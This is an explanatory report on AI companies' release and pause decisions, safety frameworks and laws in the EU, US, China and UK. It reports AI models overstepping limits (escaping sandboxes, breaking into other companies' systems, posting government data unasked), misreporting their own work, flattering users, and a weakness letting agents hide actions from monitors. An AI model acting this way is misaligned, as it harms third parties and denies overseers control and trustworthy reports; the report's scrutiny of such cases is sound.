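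This is Amodei's impression of how rivals react. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects some recruits may name a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build more capable AI, which makes others hurry too. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a leading company has more influence on the others but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Reputation may therefore spread good practices that take little time, such as publishing a test, without persuading anyone to slow down.

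### Releasing a chatbot in order to learn

OpenAI has long argued that iterative deployment, or releasing systems in steps, is itself a safety measure, which gives it another reason to release early. In April 2023 the company wrote that research and testing could not predict every way people would use or abuse its technology, so it had to learn from real use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also written that February that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

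Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the approach again in 2024, when Jan Leike left the company and complained that safety had become a lower priority. They replied that there was "no proven playbook" for building much more capable AI and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

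OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* makes a related argument that the future will be safer if power is widely distributed, because more people can then help society become resilient. The French developer Mistral, which lets people download its models, told Axios that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). These are good reasons to give many people access eventually, but they don't settle whether a developer should launch a model this month or finish testing it first.

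Experience supports the claim that use reveals faults that tests miss. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattering update within days, and OpenAI later found faults in real conversations that testers might never have imagined, such as the chatbot insisting on the wrong earthquake. Slow harms can take longer to identify. ChatGPT had been in use for more than two years before OpenAI published its first studies of users' emotional reliance on it.

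A developer can also learn from use by releasing a new version to a small share of users first. If a fault harms one user in a million each week, a trial with 1 percent of ChatGPT's users would harm about 12 people in the first week instead of 1,200. Twelve cases are enough to reveal the fault if the company recognises them.

#### Who takes the risk?

Users bear the risk of this learning, and few have knowingly agreed to it. Drug researchers have to explain the known risks to volunteers before a trial starts. Chatbot users accept terms of use, but they can hardly weigh dangers that the developer hasn't measured. People who never accepted any terms can also be harmed. If the plaintiffs are right that ChatGPT contributed to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, most of the victims may have had nothing to do with the product.

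Delaying a release can also harm people, though they are harder to identify. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, and he expects AI to speed up such discoveries. This is a strong argument for medical research with AI, but a weaker one for launching a consumer chatbot two months sooner, especially when people can keep using the previous version.

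To learn from use, a company must also be able to detect the harm through monitoring and withdraw the product. OpenAI could quickly undo the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own computers. Mistral can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Even a hosted chatbot can be hard to take away once people are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it soon brought the older model back for paying customers.

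Altman's argument about gradual change also depends on how much time passes between steps. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase. If steps of the same size come twice as often, schools, courts and families have half as long to adjust to each one.

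### Promises with exceptions

Companies wrote safety frameworks partly to settle in advance when they would stop. Since 2025, several have added exceptions or dropped the promise.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

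This is partly reasonable, because one company can't prevent much harm by withholding a dangerous ability that is already freely available elsewhere. But if two companies have such a clause, each can lower its standards a little and cite the other as the reason. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent that, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Its February 2026 policy dropped that promise, and under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, later wrote that a halt to AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

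According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approach danger thresholds. Some cited competitors. The institute's reviewers said such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also found that these four companies and xAI had published fuller frameworks than before, although some still lacked measurable thresholds or didn't make clear who decides.

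A weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean weaker safety work, because a company may drop a promise it would have broken anyway. But in the two-company example, a credible promise to wait is valuable because it gives the other company a reason to wait too. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if several well-resourced companies in different countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. The institute points out that none of them had offered to go first.

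### Pauses and a cancelled model

Within months of those findings, two of the companies did stop some of their work on their own.

OpenAI announced the first pause in August 2026. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported for TIME that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. That escape led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run for longer.

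The second pause came in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing a review of how its agents had behaved on federal websites. In one case, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. A later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI was dealing with both problems that month.

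OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut off internet access during training. It resumed on 1 October, about six days after announcing the pause.

The short pause may mean that OpenAI worked quickly, or that its standard for the safeguards wasn't very high. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. On 22 October, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

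#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a company holding back a finished model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in ChatGPT in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

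Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI scrapped the release and would work on the safety of later, more capable models instead.

Either way, poor safety results stopped a launch, whereas Google's reviewers had failed to stop Bard's. OpenAI had accepted a slight decline in GPT-5.5 only months earlier, so its limit apparently lies somewhere between GPT-5.5's results and the cancelled model's. The decision was probably also easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and expected to replace the cancelled model with a better one. Zeff calls the cancellation a "rare case" of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

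Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in September that his company had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. In August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company's systems during a test, after a configuration mistake gave it internet access. It is unclear whether the break-in led to the delay.

#### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes the pause more narrowly, as a delay of some models until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard.

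Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic is using the time to move well over 100 people from model development to security, alignment and monitoring. It has also set up restricted computing environments that make its models harder to steal. After training a more capable model, the company will now wait 14 days before using it for research on future models, although safety work can start sooner. If Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January, the training delay will last longer.

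According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is therefore good evidence against the simplest version of the competition argument. Anthropic's own policy would probably not have required it to stop with rivals that close.

But a six-week pause looks smaller next to METR's estimate. If Anthropic really is working twice as fast as a year ago, it could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92 weeks. The actual loss is smaller because the company is continuing its smaller-scale research.

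The cost of the delay to Anthropic is unclear. Amodei described the company's delays as costly, but its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. Investors may have approved of the delay, but they had other reasons to buy. The shares had fallen the week before, and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. The one-day rise therefore doesn't show whether the market rewards caution.

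### What made the companies stop

The table sorts the main cases by what prompted them.

| Trigger | Case | What the company held back or withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into another company's systems | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training |
| Agents exceeded instructions or gained internet access | OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models |
| Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
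| Unspecified safety and security concerns | Meta, 2026 | Release of a Muse model |
| Weak systems for detecting misuse | Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of some advanced models |
| Precaution, with no specific incident | Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training of its next model |
| Government order on national security grounds | Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5, days after its public release |
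| Users' complaints about flattery | OpenAI, April 2025 | An update to GPT-4o |
| Lawsuits and regulators' questions about teenagers | Character.AI, autumn 2025 | Open-ended chat for under-18s |

Most of the 2026 cases concern agents that act on their own or models that are good at hacking. A company is more likely to hold these back than a chatbot that gives a lonely person bad advice. A break-in has a date, a victim and computer records that help prove what happened, and the victim may be a government department or another company with lawyers. An agent that acts without permission also annoys the customers who pay for it. In the two-company example, these factors increase the developer's own share of the damage, which makes waiting more attractive.

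The danger itself may also justify a stronger response. A model that escapes during training could attack many organisations before anyone notices, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that has just lost control of its agents has good reason to stop training, even if nobody outside the company would find out.

Publicity still seems to matter, at least for disclosure. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a test in May 2026 in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies. Google disclosed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

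A training pause does little for people who already use a chatbot, because it delays a future model while the current one keeps running with the same faults. OpenAI's September pause was still in force when Altman announced that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users.

#### Restrictions after harm to users

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, made one of the largest changes in response to harm from ordinary conversation. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters by late November. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such conversations affect teenagers.

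Several families had sued Character.AI by then. In the best-known case, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued in October 2024, alleging that the company's chatbot had contributed to his suicide that February. The ban took effect about 13 months after her lawsuit and 21 months after his death. Character.AI had introduced milder measures in between, including a separate model for teenagers. OpenAI, by comparison, paused some training within about five weeks of the Hugging Face break-in.

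The comparison is a little unfair to Character.AI. OpenAI could establish from its own records what its agents had done, while nobody can be sure what a teenager would have done without a chatbot. A ban also takes the chatbot away from millions of users who came to no harm, and some of them may move to a less careful service. But the company benefits from the uncertainty as long as the product stays available while everyone waits for better evidence.

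OpenAI responded faster to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death. It introduced parental controls within months but kept ChatGPT open to teenagers. Since the flattering update, it has also said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, and it applied that principle to GPT-6.1 Astra's deception. For emotional reliance, OpenAI has no known failure rate at which it would hold a model back, and it measured the increase in GPT-5.4 only after people were using the model.

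## What does the law require before and after a release?

Laws in the EU and the US mostly require developers to assess their own products, publish some of the results and report serious incidents. China is the main exception, because a regulator there reviews many chatbots before the public can use them. EU and US laws don't set an acceptable failure rate for emotional reliance.

The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

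| Law | Who it covers | Before release | After release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Developers of general-purpose models | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | Keep the documents up to date | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
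| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of the most powerful models | The developer's own tests, risk reduction, security | Continued risk assessment, incident reports | AI Office | Same | Same |
| California SB 53 | Developers of very powerful models | Safety framework, report on each new model | Incident reports | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Published protocol on suicide and self-harm | Crisis referrals; annual reports from July 2027 | Injured users, through lawsuits | Damages, or $1,000 per violation if that is more | January 2026 |
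| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots, mainly those open to children | The operator's own risk assessment | Limits on children's use; outside audits by 2029 for large operators | Prosecutors, auditors, and harmed children through lawsuits | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | Mostly July 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of very powerful models | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
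| China's generative AI measures | Public services that could influence public opinion | Security assessment and filing | Removal and reporting of illegal content | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, fines under other laws | August 2023 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Chatbots that search the web or let users share content | The provider's own risk assessment | Removal of illegal content, protection of children | Ofcom | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | 2025 |

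### The European Union

The AI Act has two levels of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises both. Every developer has to document its model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of its training data. If a model has "systemic risk", the developer must also reduce the risks, protect the model from hackers, report serious incidents and test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

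A Code of Practice, written by independent experts, describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of very capable models to test them, but it doesn't require outside testers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in November 2026 that the Act does require testing by outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Code calls for independent testers, with exceptions, for example when a developer has searched for a qualified one and found none.

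Neither the Act nor the Code gives outside testers a say in the launch. A developer that follows the Code sends the AI Office a report at about the time of release and doesn't have to wait for a reply.

The Code names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks. Emotional reliance could be one, but developers largely decide for themselves whether it is.

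The EU bans a few kinds of AI. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or run AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines go up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

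#### Has the Commission used its powers?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but so far it has mainly asked questions.

The first requests for information went out that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered developers' security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48 reported that the 30 or more companies had answered questions about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that most were asked about their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI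 Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, because he represents developers and saw the process from their side.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

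Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and a duty to report does little good in those cases.

Virkkunen said the Commission always starts with requests for information and can open investigations later. By late November, no fine or formal investigation under these rules had been reported. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the requests may lead to further action. But in an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. More requests for information won't solve that problem, and the groups call on the EU to build the capacity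 to check claims about computing power and test results.

### California

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. The report must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require companies to use them.

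SB 53 may be most useful for holding companies to their promises, because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and explains why. The law therefore doesn't discourage companies from openly dropping a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

SB 53 is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. Emotional reliance could harm far more than 50 people without meeting that definition, because each case is a separate incident.

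SB 243 addresses harm to individuals from companion chatbots, which the law defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how the company advertises it, and LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* reports that it includes ChatGPT. The operator must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*, an analysis of a later bill, describes these as existing duties.

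#### Adam's Law

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, an operator has to assess the risks to children before it releases a new companion chatbot or substantially changes an existing one. The assessment has to summarise the results of any tests for physical, financial and severe psychological harm, among other harms. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks has to explain why it ran no other tests.

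A substantial change is any update that "materially changes" what the chatbot does or how well it works. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o would probably have counted, since users noticed the difference within days. The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively. An operator that had no test for flattery, like OpenAI in April 2025, would find that hard to justify.

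Other rules apply while children use the chatbot:

- Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may use it for one hour at a time and two hours a day.
- The operator has to take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.
- If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It can choose to do only one of these.

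An operator doesn't need approval for its risk assessment and doesn't have to send it to the state. The law relies instead on outside audits. Large operators must have one by 2029 and another every two years after that. A company that launches its first companion chatbot after 2028 needs an audit before launching. An existing operator needs an extra audit before an update only if its own risk assessment shows that the update makes the chatbot more dangerous to children.

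That last condition gives operators a reason to test less thoroughly. A company that finds a new risk has to pay for an audit and may have to delay the update, but it can go ahead if its testing is too careless to find the risk. The next regular audit might expose this, but it could be almost two years away, and by then the company may have replaced the chatbot several times.

The public will also learn fairly little from the audits. The operator publishes a high-level summary, and the Attorney General gets a somewhat fuller one but can demand the whole report only for cause. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue need no audits until 2032. This probably exempts most specialised companion apps until then, although they are the products most clearly designed for emotional relationships.

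Penalties under Adam's Law can be large because they grow with the number of children affected. A negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 per child, so one that affected 100,000 children could cost up to $500 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, regardless of how many people use the model. Harmed children and their parents can also sue under Adam's Law, but only over the protections that apply during use. Only a public prosecutor can act against an operator that skips the risk assessment.

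The law also seems to contain an accidental gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards users the operator knows are minors, such as telling them that they are talking to a machine. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, and this one sets no later date for the deletion, so these duties would probably end six months before most of the new protections start on 1 July 2027. During that time, children may have less legal protection than they have now, although the rules on suicide and self-harm stay in force.

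#### Rules for the auditors

Two other laws that Newsom signed that week concern the people who do the checking. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives, reported. Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit rules. Now that AB 1405 has passed, the version that applies leaves out detailed requirements for auditors' independence, presumably because the register covers them.

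SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law doesn't require companies to have an audit to release or run a chatbot. Companies may still want one because they can use it as evidence if someone sues them, although it doesn't settle the case. The auditors may accept payment from the company they assess, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating these organizations.

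### Other states and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents from January 2027. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, so it will have regular outside checks on catastrophic risks before California does.

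A federal law could override all of these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress is not known to have passed a law that overrides them. Trump's order also called for national legislation to replace state rules but exempted child safety, so Adam's Law is probably less likely to be overridden than SB 53.

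No federal law requires a company to test a chatbot before releasing it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, usually after a product is on the market. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders don't require the companies to change anything.

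#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what it calls "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press described this as a promise to "self-police". Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

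An external auditor would add a check on companies that don't have one, and the accord may provide it years before California's audits do. But signing is voluntary, so a company can withdraw or choose a lenient auditor. Companies have already weakened several voluntary promises about pausing, and the accord has no penalty for weakening this one.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must do a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most popular chatbots. In practice, officials review the company's assessment and can try the chatbot, and the company launches it once the filing is complete.

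A technical standard from 2024 describes the assessment. It lists 31 kinds of risk and requires the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The chatbot answers at least 1,000 questions drawn from these, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

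These numbers are less strict than they look, because a chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The content of the test matters even more. The first group of risks is political, including content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and false information. A chatbot that avoids forbidden political topics could pass and still encourage a lonely user's dependence. Prior review has evidently not led DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba to publish how they look for dangerous abilities in their models, though they may look for them in private.

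Since 15 July 2026, China has had separate rules for human-like services such as AI companions. The regulator's December 2025 draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, human intervention when a user talks about suicide, and a security assessment for services with at least a million registered users. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would switch off their custom human-like agents. This suggests the rules changed what companies offered, but some harmless agents presumably disappeared too.

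### The United Kingdom

Britain has strict rules for products and for online platforms, but some chatbots fall under neither. Product safety law mainly covers tangible goods. A talking toy has to be safe before a shop can sell it, but an app that offers the same conversation is not a tangible good.

The Online Safety Act was written for services where people see other people's content. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if it searches several websites or lets users share what it produces. A chatbot that only answers one person from its own model may not be covered. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Much dangerous advice, such as a wrong drug dose, would still fall outside those duties because it is legal.

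The EU has dealt with part of the same problem through liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. European families will therefore not have to argue, as families in California do, over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, though they will still have to show that it was defective. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. It doesn't require tests before release, but it makes skipping them riskier.

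### What falls between the laws

Whether a company must report a chatbot user's death to the state depends on how the law defines an incident. California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues list. They include deaths from the theft of a model or from a loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition. If an adult in California died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, the death would not fit any of these categories. If the user were a child, Adam's Law would require the company to tell a parent and keep the conversations for three years, but not to tell the state.

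The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a death that an AI system indirectly led to. But someone has to conclude that the chatbot contributed. Usually only the company can see the conversations, so if it doesn't investigate, it has nothing to report.

OpenAI might not have had to tell California about the break-in at Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI incidents of the year. The state's clause on loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

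The larger gap is in who judges the evidence before a launch. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that under both the EU AI Act and SB 53, the company chooses the method, defines the harmful behaviour and runs the test. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for ethical machine learning, contrasts this with food, where EU law defines what is safe and authorities take samples to check.

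The comparison with food shows that a company can be free to launch a product without also deciding what counts as safe. It doesn't show that every chatbot update needs approval, since most food doesn't need a licence before it goes on sale either. OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.5 despite its slightly worse behaviour may have been sensible, but the EU's and California's rules set no limit on how much worse the model could have been before OpenAI was barred from releasing it.

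## What further checks have been proposed, and would they work?

Most proposals for further checks would take a decision away from the developer, such as whether a chatbot is ready for release or whether an update needs new tests. Others would leave these decisions with the developer but make bad ones more expensive.

### Approval before release

The strictest proposals would require outside approval before a company could release a new model, as happens with medicines. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, argues that developers should be free to experiment in their laboratories but should have to test a model thoroughly before making it widely available. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* adds that insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but no fund could make up for a catastrophe.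 That is a good reason to license models that might help someone build a weapon, but a weaker one to license a chatbot that gives poor pension advice, because a court can order compensation for bad advice.

Two British parliamentary committees called for further checks in autumn 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed that high-risk systems could need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls for a new regulator that could delay or forbid a release and suspend a service if the company can't control the risks, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable,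 and the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that developers use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to run rigorous safety tests on their models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it (TIME, *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*). In November 2026 he released recommendations from four experts that go further in some ways. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In Washington, Senator Maggie Hassan has called for stronger safeguards before release.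 The Trump administration considered a federal review of new models in May, but the review would not necessarily have blocked any of them (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026).

#### What would the regulator test?

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that one licensing body could cover the wide range of risks from chatbots (Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*). A chatbot will discuss almost anything, whereas a drug treats a particular disease, so a drug trial can measure whether patients recover and what side effects they have.

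Scams illustrate the difficulty. In December 2025 Hassan and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to AI companies about criminals who use generative AI to find targets, collect details about them and tailor a scam to each one. The Joint Economic Committee published the letters. An honest salesperson might ask a chatbot for help with similar tasks, so a test can't simply count refusals.

A regulator could start by testing for a short list of serious harms, such as encouraging self-harm or emotional reliance, and set a maximum failure rate for each. The first of the ten gaps the Commons committee listed is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. A short list would miss new dangers, but it would stop companies from skipping tests for the harms on it.

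#### How long would approval take?

Some harms take weeks to develop. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people for 28 days to study loneliness and dependence. If a company updated its chatbot every week and every update needed a trial of that size and length, four trials would be running at any time, and the company would need about 51,000 volunteers a year. Users could still get weekly updates, but each one would arrive four weeks late.

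The delay would do the most damage when the update fixes a fault. If a fault harms one user in a million each week, a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users would harm another 4,800 people during the four-week wait. Companies would therefore need permission to make urgent fixes immediately and test them afterwards. Some would be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent, so the regulator would have to check how they used the exemption.

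A more practical system would require a regulator's approval only for new models and large changes. This would protect testing time, because a company couldn't shorten the tests to meet a launch date. The tests would also cover risks better if the regulator chose them well. But someone would have to define what counts as a large change.

### Which updates need new tests?

Existing rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without specifying how big a change has to be. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead.

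| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift past a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Behaviour | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | The developer changes the standing instructions, filters, search tools or other parts of the system | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

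Software could check the first two triggers quickly. Suppose a chatbot praises a terrible plan in 500 of 10,000 tests before an update and in 600 afterwards. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 60, so the company would have good evidence that the update had made the chatbot more flattering.

Rare faults are harder to catch before release. GPT-5.4's increase in failures on emotional reliance would have meant about three failures instead of one in a test of 10,000 replies, and even OpenAI's much larger simulation did not detect it. The triggers would therefore also need to use data from after release.

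A company could also train a model to keep its answers to the test prompts stable while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. Disclosing changes to a filter could also help attackers, so a developer could give the sensitive details to the regulator and publish only the date and type of change.

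The main weakness is in the second row of the table: if a chatbot's behaviour changed dramatically, the developer would only have to update a document, unless the change also set off the capability trigger. Abraham and Bucknall offer the thresholds as illustrations, so a regulator could add a second, higher threshold for behaviour and require new tests when a change crossed it.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

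Even if a regulator set the standards, someone would have to check whether the companies met them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, proposes that outside experts use confidential information to assess the companies' safety and security practices. The proposed levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if a company tried to deceive the auditor.

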